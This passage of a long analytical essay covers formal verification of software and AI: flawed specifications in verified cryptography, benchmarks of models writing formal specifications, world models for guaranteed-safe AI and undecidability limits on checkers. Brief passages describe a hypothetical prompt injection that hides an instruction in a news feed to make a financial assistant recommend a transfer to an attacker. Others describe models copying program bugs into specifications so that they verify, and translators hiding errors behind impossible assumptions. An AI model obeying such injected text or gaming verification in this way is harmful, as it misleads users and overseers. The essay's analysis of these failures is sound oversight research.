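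TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to build, uses a language model to write several candidate programs and then finds inputs on which they disagree. The user answers questions about those inputs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", a user might reject [2, 2] as the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], which establishes that the result should contain no repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it. The questions never cover a misunderstanding that all the candidates share, and generating enough candidates for large programs takes a lot of computation.

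The approved examples are already a partial specification, and Lahiri places them at one end of a range. Assertions that a program checks as it runs come next, followed by logical contracts that a verifier proves for all inputs. Special-purpose languages, in which the specification is complete enough to generate the program, are at the far end. 3DGen, a system of this last kind, has turned the prose of internet standards into verified parsers for 20 network formats.

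### Specification errors in verified software

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports errors in libcrux, a cryptographic library that comes with machine-checked proofs. One was in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key. A step of the method takes a number y of d bits, computes 3329y / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. In integer arithmetic, one adds half the divisor and then rounds down:

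⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification instead added 1,664, the right constant for the reverse step, which divides by 3,329. With d = 4 and y = 0, it gave 104, but the correct answer is 0.

The library's code did this step correctly, so trying to prove that it met the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the proof tool assume this result without proving it. The wrong constant remained from August 2024 to February 2026. In another module, a lemma stated that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. The default build never checked the lemma, although the documentation listed the module as fully verified.

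Symbolic Software was openly quarrelling with the library's maker, Cryspen (the "CE Labs" of the title), which had just written that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". The quarrel matters little here because anyone can redo the arithmetic. More importantly, the wrong constant harmed nobody, since the code didn't contain it. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. The failures that users noticed, in the messaging app Signal's encryption, came from the unverified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs over nine years in an older library, HACL*, which has 245,000 lines of verified source.

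Other failures come from requirements that nobody wrote down. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression program in Lean (a programming language and proof assistant), and proved theorems about it. One main theorem is that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy this, so lean-zip also needs its theorems about the compression format.

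*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude tested a program 105 million times without knowing that it had been verified. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. But the program crashed on a 156-byte file whose header gave the size of its data as several exabytes, because no theorem covered the code that reads archive headers. Claude also found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on. Similarly, in 2011, testers of the verified C compiler CompCert found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations. In all these cases, the proofs held wherever someone had stated the right property and run the check.

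### Letting a model write the specification

Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary language into a formal language. It has become more important because AI has made proofs easy to produce, but someone still has to state what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq, another proof language, for a single verification project.

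Measuring how well models write formal specifications is hard. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two earlier benchmarks. CLEVER requires a model to write a specification and a program, and to prove the specification equivalent to a hidden reference. The success rate was 0.6 per cent, but this is a poor measure of specification quality because even a perfect specification fails if the model can't find the proof. VERINA tests code, specifications and proofs separately, but still relies mainly on reference specifications.

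Their own method, COINS, replaces the equivalence proof with concrete cases. For each of 164 small programming problems, a prover tries to show that the specification accepts every known correct output, and then that it accepts some wrong ones. A specification succeeds if the prover can show this for all the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 per cent of the problems. However, when human experts wrote the specifications, the same prover could confirm all the correct outputs for only 30 per cent of the problems, so the model's score was close to the highest possible with this prover.

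*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by turning specifications into programs and running them. It uses 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, along with "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems, and the next best model did so for 57.8 per cent. Newer models have since overtaken both. The experiment also showed that a model can solve a problem without being able to specify it. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was faulty.

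Translation errors have become rare in textbook mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, even without tools. An AI judge accepted 83 per cent of each model's translations, and a closer review classified only 4 of the judge's 54 rejections as real errors. Opus 5.5 took part in that review, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

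Software is harder, partly because the model is often given an existing program that may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs and the requirements the programs were supposed to meet. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of them. With GPT-5.5, 33 faulty programs passed verification, mostly because the model had copied the bug into the specification. The models ran with their thinking mode off, so they can probably do better.

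A developer who trains or selects models by how often their specifications verify rewards them for copying the program. In one problem, a diamond starts as a single cell and grows at each stage by adding every neighbouring cell. A correct program returns the number of cells at stage n as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it specified that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved this at once. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the number of cells stage by stage, which is closer to the requirement, but the verifier couldn't prove that this definition agrees with the formula. Across 500 correct programs and three models, 22.7 per cent of specifications verified when the models saw only the program, and 18.5 per cent when they also saw the requirement.

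Language models also fall back on memorised material. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store. Claude essentially reproduced the published model of the algorithm that Etcd is based on. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In that benchmark, formal models written by leading language models scored near 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the real code.

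### Ways to catch a bad specification

A specification can be too loose, so that it accepts wrong behaviour, or too strict, so that it rejects right behaviour. A loose one gives false assurance. A strict one adds to the capability cost, because the verifier turns away good systems. (Researchers often use "sound" and "complete" for the two virtues, but Lahiri and Agarwal and colleagues assign the words in opposite ways.)

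The easiest way to check a specification is to test it on examples. It should accept a known correct output and reject altered versions of it. For sorting, take the input [2, 1, 2], the correct output [1, 2, 2] and four altered outputs: [ ], [2, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3] and [1, 1, 2]. A specification that requires only ascending order rejects one of the four. Adding the length requirement brings this to two, and the finished specification rejects all four. An author can run this check before anyone writes code.

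The score depends on which alterations the tester thinks of. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 77 per cent of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted everything they should, but only 58 per cent also rejected the invalid inputs and wrong outputs, most of which came from the hacks. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores the conditions on inputs and on outputs separately, so a low score shows which part needs repair.

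A tester can also run the verifier on programs with known bugs. If a buggy program passes, the specification is too loose or has copied the bug. The tester learns less if the program fails. With specifications written by GPT-5.5, 694 of Wang and colleagues' faulty programs failed verification, but only 235 of those specifications were demonstrably faithful. Many of the rest were wrong in other ways or too complicated to classify. A nonsensical specification rejects every program, so the tester also needs to run the verifier on a correct program. Even then, a failure may only mean that the prover stopped before finding a proof.

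Some specifications hold vacuously, because their assumptions can never be true. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives translators deliberately false steps, such as "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). One translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. All the translators trained specifically for formalisation often hid errors in this or similar ways, while general-purpose models did so much less.

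A tool can detect this by searching for one case that satisfies all the assumptions. It won't detect assumptions that are satisfied only in rare cases. Suppose the hospital robot's sensor reports distances in centimetres, but the author of the speed limit meant metres. The rule "if d < 2, then v ≤ 0.5" then applies only when somebody is within two centimetres. That can happen, so the formula passes the vacuity check even though it protects almost nobody.

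Another check is to translate the formula back into words and compare them with the original. This helps people who can't read logic, but the translation may not show how a particular library defines a symbol. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a translated theorem claimed that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions and the theorem is false. Translated back into English, the theorem would look correct. One of the three human reviewers and one of the two AI judges gave it full marks.

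AI judges can compare a formula with the original text directly, but they miss a good deal. GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 specifications of its own that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong. Judges also become less useful as translators improve. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of rejections that are real errors as

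e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose the judge accepts 10 per cent of wrong translations and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 of those and 70 correct ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of those and 99 correct ones, so only 8 per cent of its rejections are real errors. A person who reviews the rejections then spends most of their time on false alarms and never sees the one error the judge missed.

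Checking programs written by models tend to be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 configurations of AI agents, and in every one the checkers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. In many cases, the agent had tested its checker only on solutions that met the checker's own unjustified conditions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) likewise finds that models invent code requirements that are not in the specification.

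People still have to read something after all these checks, and the usual aim is to limit this to the definitions, the theorem and the list of assumptions, without the proof. Keles would also retire the phrase "formally verified software", so that developers would have to name the properties they had verified and what they had trusted. But people don't always read even a short text carefully. The wrong constant in ML-KEM was in a one-line formula by the company's chief research scientist, and the specification that the empty list satisfies was two lines long.

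The proof checker also needs scrutiny. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of a few lines appear checked. Anthropic's real proof is 13 million lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and has since been fixed by Lean's developers. Running a proof through a second, independently written checker makes such a failure less likely, but doesn't reveal whether the theorem states what was intended.

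### Rules in ordinary language

There is no formula for much of what people want from a chatbot, so AI companies also write specifications in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and rely on the model to interpret them. This approach is Level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. These documents can cover honesty, tact and situations their authors didn't foresee, and anybody can read them and object to them.

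Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, agree that people without special training can write such documents. They object that the developer trains the principles into the model's weights, which leaves no separate specification that an auditor could check a decision against. That claim is too strong, because a company can still publish, number and revise the text. But auditors lack a reliable way to trace what the model does back to a particular clause.

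They argue more broadly that specification is the undeveloped layer of AI oversight. Every other part depends on it, since specifications define what a monitor should flag, what a permission system should allow and what counts as passing a test. Yet in their view the field has no shared vocabulary or design principles for specifications, no standard way to combine them and no routine for approving changes. They illustrate this with an imagined assistant at a financial firm that summarises news for clients. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, and the assistant drafts an email recommending an immediate transfer to the attacker's account. They say the firm lacked a checkable rule that text from the news feed may inform a summary but may not lead to recommendations of action.

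Kumar and Jha's general argument is persuasive, but their example is weaker than they suggest. A program can track which text came from the news feed, but somebody or something has to judge whether an email recommends an action. The firm could mechanically enforce a cruder rule, such as blocking any draft with an account number that isn't in the client's file, but this would also block some legitimate emails. Kumar and Jha also concede that the access-control language Cedar already has exact semantics, composable policies and versioned governance within its own domain. They have not yet reported measured results for their prototype.

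Ordinary language is unreliable even when authors try to be exact. Of the 227 textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues used, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context when extracted. When pairs of human reviewers judged whether a sample of translations was faithful, they agreed in only 76 to 91 per cent of cases. A document about honesty and harm presumably leaves more room for disagreement than one about topology. Ranking the rules helps, as it did for Ozer and Nti's coding agents, but only with conflicts that the people who wrote them have noticed.

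Some systems combine the two kinds of specification. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model break an instruction into small factual questions and write the logic that connects the answers, which a solver then checks. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The solver confirms that the $750 total is within budget but finds that the hotel stay starts a day too early, a mismatch that a model judging the whole record at once might overlook.

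Averaged over three benchmarks, this improved accuracy by 16.6 per cent compared with a model acting as judge. However, the reference answers came from a majority vote of three leading models, one of which was also the judge in the main comparison, so the figure measures agreement with those models. The solver also depends on the facts it is given. If the model misreads the arrival date, the solver will reach a wrong verdict even though its logic is valid. The method works best when the facts, such as dates and prices, come straight from structured records. For a rule such as "don't mislead the user", nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the facts.

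## What a proof assumes about the world

A solver that checks a travel booking can reach a wrong verdict if someone gives it the wrong dates. The proof about the hospital robot likewise depends on the world model, which describes the corridor and the people in it. The proof shows that the robot brakes in time if visitors never move faster than 1.5 metres per second, but it doesn't show that visitors will keep to that limit.

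Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain bugs in the program but gave no assurance about the parachute, the Martian wind or a faulty transistor. Researchers disagree about whether proofs for AI systems can ever cover physical factors like these.

### Six levels of world model

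Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on the same principle as specifications. The examples are for the hospital robot:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | The robot has practised in other hospitals |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust | A system that proposes theories of how visitors move |
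| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which experts have fully audited | A readable program for corridors, doors and visitors |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | Equations for the brakes, derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The controller never commands more than 1.5 metres per second |

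The Level 5 example holds even if the wheels have fallen off, because it concerns the command and not the motion. The speed limit near people can't be proved from the software alone, because the software doesn't determine where people are.

At Level 4, a "sound abstraction" is a simplified description that includes everything the underlying physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious, mainly because of the immense computation it would take. They suggest building such models in layers, just as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. A system can also mix levels, using a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

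They doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of a complex environment, such as an economy or an ecosystem, by hand. A language model might write it instead, as a program that experts can read. The program's predictions would still have to be accurate, and they expect this to be one of the main difficulties.

### Allowing for a wrong model

A world model can include doubt about itself. Suppose the hospital has two models of its visitors. In one, everybody walks, and the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the speed limit during a shift. In the other, some people run, and the chance is 1 in 500. If the hospital gives the second model a probability of 5 per cent, the overall chance is

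0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.002 ≈ 0.00011

This narrowly fails a requirement of at most 1 in 10,000. At 4 per cent, the robot would pass. Whether the robot passes therefore depends on a number the hospital has to estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues hope machines can learn such weights from data.

The alternative is to put both kinds of visitor in one set of allowed behaviours and require the robot to cope with all of them. Nobody then has to estimate how common runners are, and the guarantee is more reliable because the set is larger. But the larger set also makes the robot slower. If runners move at 4 metres per second, the robot has to start braking when any person is 7 metres away, instead of 4.5.

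Neither method helps with something that nobody included, such as a bed rolling down a ramp. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification relative to the model for n steps, then the system will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Take one step per second and a one-in-a-million chance that the model is wrong:

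| Period | Steps (n) | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift | 28,800 | 97.2% |
| One day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| Thirty days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |

These figures are lower limits. Most errors in a model do no harm, so a robot with a 7.5 per cent guarantee may well get through the month without a breach, but the proof gives little reason to expect that. To guarantee 99.99 per cent over a single shift, the hospital would need a model that is wrong only about once every 290 million seconds, or nine years of continuous use. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by watching one corridor for a few months.

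The bound also needs an assumption about how errors relate to one another, which Dalrymple and colleagues don't state. Full independence is enough, and so is the weaker condition that the chance of an error at the next step, given no errors so far, is at most ε. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which is 91.4 per cent for a day and provides no guarantee for thirty days.

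When errors cluster, the chance of a month without one can be higher than the formula suggests. Suppose the model is wrong for one second in a million on average, but its errors come in episodes of 1,000 seconds, perhaps during fire drills. An episode then begins about once in a billion seconds, and the chance of a month without one is 99.7 per cent.

Dependence between failures matters most when engineers rely on backups. If two sensors each miss a person once in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million. If they miss people because smoke blinds both, the joint rate is still close to 1 in 1,000. An attacker who finds and deliberately triggers the model's mistakes makes ε meaningless, because errors no longer happen by chance.

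Run-time monitoring with a trusted backup can help a good deal. If the robot's monitor catches 99 per cent of the errors early enough for the backup to prevent a breach, ε falls to one in 100 million and the thirty-day guarantee rises from 7.5 to 97.4 per cent. But the backup needs its own model of what is safe, since standing still is reasonable for a robot in a corridor but not for a car on a motorway.

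Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. This makes each proof easier to find. The overall guarantee improves only if the model is corrected between periods, because otherwise thirty guarantees of 91.7 per cent multiply to the same 7.5 per cent.

### The DNA synthesiser

The dispute over world models has centred on machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus and then hire a laboratory to make its DNA. They propose that the AI system would only produce designs that were provably safe for humans, and the synthesiser would only run with a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar system that would check whether the risk of harmful uses of a sequence is below a set limit. It would also have to accept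 sequences that benefit people.

Critics of both papers argued in 2024 that such guarantees were out of reach, at least in the near term. Their case rests on three premises:

1. **Nobody has complete rules for biology or society.** To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to predict what it does in a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is no easier, since whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone may depend on who repeats it and where.
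2. **Nobody has enough data on initial conditions.** Even perfect rules need a starting point. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.
3. **A proof about a design does not transfer to the physical machine.** The buyer of a synthesiser would have to confirm that its chips and wiring match the design and contain no hidden back door. Somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even tell which system is answering.

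They concluded that proofs about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of it, over short periods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model has "just moved" the problem, because they must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the synthesiser would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

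Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, a list of proposed projects, Hatfield-Dodds argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and institutions around a machine. As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds asks readers to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on securing DNA synthesis. The same sequence might be part of a weapon or a defence depending on the laboratory, so a model of the molecule alone could not be used to distinguish the two.

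### Physics and bounds

Omohundro has answered the critics at length. To the objection that the rules are missing, Omohundro replies that physicists already have them. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience, and engineers have precise models, based on these theories, of beams, fluids and circuits.

This is probably right about the fundamental laws, but it doesn't provide a usable model. Nobody can calculate from particle physics what a virus will do to a patient. Engineers simplify at every layer, and often check the result by experiment because they can't derive it. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors from these simplifications as a challenge for future research. Until someone does this for biology, the premise about missing rules holds in practice.

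Omohundro has a better answer to the lack of data. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro points out that a proof doesn't need to simulate a system, only to put bounds on what it can do. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The kinetic part can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). Somebody who knows only an upper limit on the energy can therefore say for all time how far the weight will travel, without knowing where it started. The robot's braking rule works in much the same way, since it requires a limit on how fast visitors move and not a prediction of where each will go.

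Bounds of this kind answer the premise about initial conditions wherever someone can find them, as engineers often can for machines. But nobody has a comparable quantity for the human immune system, and a bound loose enough to be certain, such as "the patient may fall ill", would lead the synthesiser to reject nearly everything.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety against a powerful adversary requires proof. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it.

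The theorem shows only that a property with no proof fails in some world that fits the axioms, and that world may not be ours. For example, if the hospital's axioms put no limit on how fast visitors move, there is no proof that the robot obeys its speed limit, even if nobody ever runs there. It is more dangerous for the axioms to wrongly rule out running, because the proof then goes through and an adversary can make the robot break the limit by sending in a runner.

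### Explicit assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model simply makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

The point about explicitness is a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds, because moving a problem can be useful if people can then examine it. A regulator can object to "visitors never exceed 1.5 metres per second", but can't easily object to an assumption implicit in a neural network's training data. Threat modelling also relies on assumptions about the world, usually less exact ones.

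Making an assumption explicit doesn't make it true, however, and people can have good evidence that something is safe without a model of how it works. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, but regulators approve drugs largely based on trials in patients, because nobody can deduce a drug's effects from a model of the body. Trials instead assume that future patients will resemble the ones in the trial. Testing a self-driving car has the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe miles may stop being good evidence if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around the car. Hatfield-Dodds favours using both trials and models, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, which makes sense because the two fail in different circumstances.

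Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, as the most worrying ones are supposed to, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner needs to be right only about the plan it chooses, and it can correct mistakes along the way, while a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do. The planner's model could also be a black box at Level 1, which no expert could audit. And a system with a poor model of the world can still do great harm by accident. This reply does little to answer the premises about missing rules and data.

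### From the proof to the machine

Tegmark and Omohundro propose connecting proofs to physical machines through hardware that checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before it acts, and erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues would build larger systems from such parts, down to sensors and processors with proofs based on physics. A buyer would then only have to trust a few standard components instead of inspecting a whole synthesiser.

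This would reduce the gap between proof and machine, but it needs its own world model of what attackers can do to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a chip in which a rare instruction gradually charges a hidden capacitor until a back door opens. Omohundro gives a similar example from construction, where an engineer's equations for a steel beam no longer apply if someone has sabotaged the steel.

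Goldhaber and Omohundro's list includes a small test of the idea, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock involves no biology and very little data, so the main difficulty is modelling every way of tampering with it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would produce such a lock by the end of 2026, and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started. So far, the bet is better evidence of how few people work on such proofs than of whether they are possible.

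### Properties that need little modelling

The most effective reply is to promise less. Tegmark and Omohundro expect large gains from properties that are easy to specify, particularly in computer security. The synthesiser shows how much the choice of property matters:

| What the synthesiser guarantees | What the world model has to cover |
|---|---|
| It makes nothing that could harm people | Viruses, human bodies and what customers do with the product |
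| It makes nothing on a list of known pathogens | How the machine turns an order into a molecule |
| It makes only sequences that an authority has signed | The signature check and attempts to tamper with it |

The critics' premises about biology are decisive against the guarantee in the top row but hardly affect the other two, which require no prediction about anybody's health. Omohundro has since defended the signature version, in which a committee or a government database determines what is safe and the machine only enforces it. This leaves the biology to human judgement, as laboratories do now. It also depends on signatures being unforgeable, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

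This kind of guarantee is worth having, though it is much weaker than the one originally proposed. A synthesiser that checks sequences against a list of dangerous ones will still make any that the list omits, and one that checks for a committee's signature will make a dangerous sequence if the committee approves it by mistake. The premise about physical machines also still applies, because somebody has to ensure that the synthesiser in the lab contains the verified checker.

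Pure software avoids more of these problems. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, describes using AI to write verified code, and an attempt to produce a verified version of the messaging app Signal. A proof about code requires a model of the programming language and the processor, which people designed to follow exact rules. But a computer proven to admit only people with the right password will still admit a thief who has stolen one.

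## Why a sound checker turns away safe programs

Even for pure software, which needs no model of the outside world, no checker can approve every safe program and refuse every unsafe one. A sound checker never approves an unsafe program, so it must refuse some safe ones. How much capability is lost depends on which safe programs it refuses and whether anyone wanted to run them.

### A puzzle and a safe

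The limit comes from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure does this correctly for all programs. Suppose one did, and call it D. Number all the programs, and write a program G that takes a number n and uses D to find out whether program n stops on input n. G runs for ever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "runs for ever". Since G is also a program, it has a number. When G receives its own number as input, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

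*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether a program may run. The rule is that a program must never open the safe. For any program M and input w, someone can write a program that runs M on w and, if M stops, opens the safe. This program is safe exactly when M never stops on w. A checker that always finished, approved every safe program and refused every unsafe one would therefore solve the halting problem.

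Every checker of unrestricted programs has at least one of three defects: it approves some unsafe programs, refuses some safe ones, or never finishes on some programs. A checker that always gives an answer and never approves an unsafe program must therefore refuse some safe ones.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for all programs, which ones have such a property. The theorem applies to whether a program ever leaks a patient's record, because that depends on what the program does. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "open", which is easy to check.

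Programs that look ordinary can be hard to check. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved as of November 2026.

### What evidence can establish

A gatekeeper with unlimited patience might hope to do better by waiting for evidence. Pérez-Acle gives it two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every program that a rulebook covers must have a certificate, though finding it may take for ever. The results differ between kinds of rule:

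| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

In the example of the safe, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps the program takes to open the safe. If every safe program had a certificate of safety, there would be one for every puzzle without a solution. The gatekeeper could then solve the halting problem by running the puzzle while searching for a certificate of safety, since one of the two would eventually succeed.

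Confidentiality is even harder to check. Two reports that match so far may differ in the next line, and if one report is missing a line that the other has, the program writing it may just be slower. Answering every request is a liveness property, so a delay of any length doesn't prove a violation, because the answer may still come. Nor does a record of answered requests guarantee that the program will answer the next one.

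Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm that a program's visible behaviour belongs to a category exactly when a finite record is enough to show this for any behaviour in the category. The practical advice is to require a program to do something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. The hospital could require its robot to test its brakes before its first trip, and a short log would prove compliance. But a robot that passes its brake test can still run into somebody later, so rules of this form can't replace rules that something must never happen.

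People can still prove that particular programs are safe, but no single sound rulebook covers all of them. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any given sound rulebook, a safe program q that it doesn't permit. The program searches for a certificate that the rulebook permits q, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would open the safe, and the rulebook would have permitted an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore has no certificate for q, so q searches forever and never opens the safe.

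The code for q consists of the rulebook's verifier and a fixed wrapper, so a rulebook of n bits fails to approve a safe program of about n bits. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added fewer than 950 characters each time. Adding q to the rulebook by hand doesn't help, because the same construction then gives another safe program that the longer rulebook fails to approve.

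### Time limits

If every program must finish within T steps, the checker can answer the question by running the program for T steps, but it can't always answer much sooner. A program can run the checker on its own code and, if the checker answers well before the limit, use the remaining steps to do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about T steps on such a program, which is no faster than running it.

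Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One ran each program for the full limit and was always right. The other seven took shortcuts, such as running the program for half the limit, searching its text for the forbidden operation or flipping a coin. At every limit, each of the seven was wrong about the program written against it.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through all the states a program can reach. A program with m bits of memory has up to 2ᵐ of them. Checking 2¹⁰⁰ states at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Finite memory therefore removes the logical obstacle, but checking every state is still impossible in practice. Shields instead block the forbidden action while the program runs, which avoids having to predict whether the program will attempt it.

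### What a gatekeeper can still promise

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. Let O be the programs it is obliged to admit and P all the permitted ones. It needs a set A that it can check, such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Under Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always answers can meet its obligations exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. A set is decidable if a procedure can always determine, in finite time, whether something belongs to it. For example, a gatekeeper that only has to admit programs that load a number and return it can recognise them by their text. The theorem therefore replaces an impossible demand with a design question about which programs people need.

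A crude choice of A can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine with three, four or five states, which are small enough to settle exactly. A checker that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3 per cent of the safe five-state ones. For confidentiality, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. An exact checker would have admitted all the safe machines, so these losses come from the crude choice of A, not from undecidability.

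Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to see how often the hard cases occur by chance. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost at once. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test run missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 32-step run missed 0.2 per cent, and a run of 128 steps or more missed none. Longer runs didn't remove one error in the confidentiality test, which rejected up to 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs because they published the same endless report at two different speeds.

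Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That is right for the population of random 24-instruction programs, but nobody deploys programs like these. Deliberately written software runs longer and does more, so the burden of checking it has to be measured separately.

### Programs written to be provable

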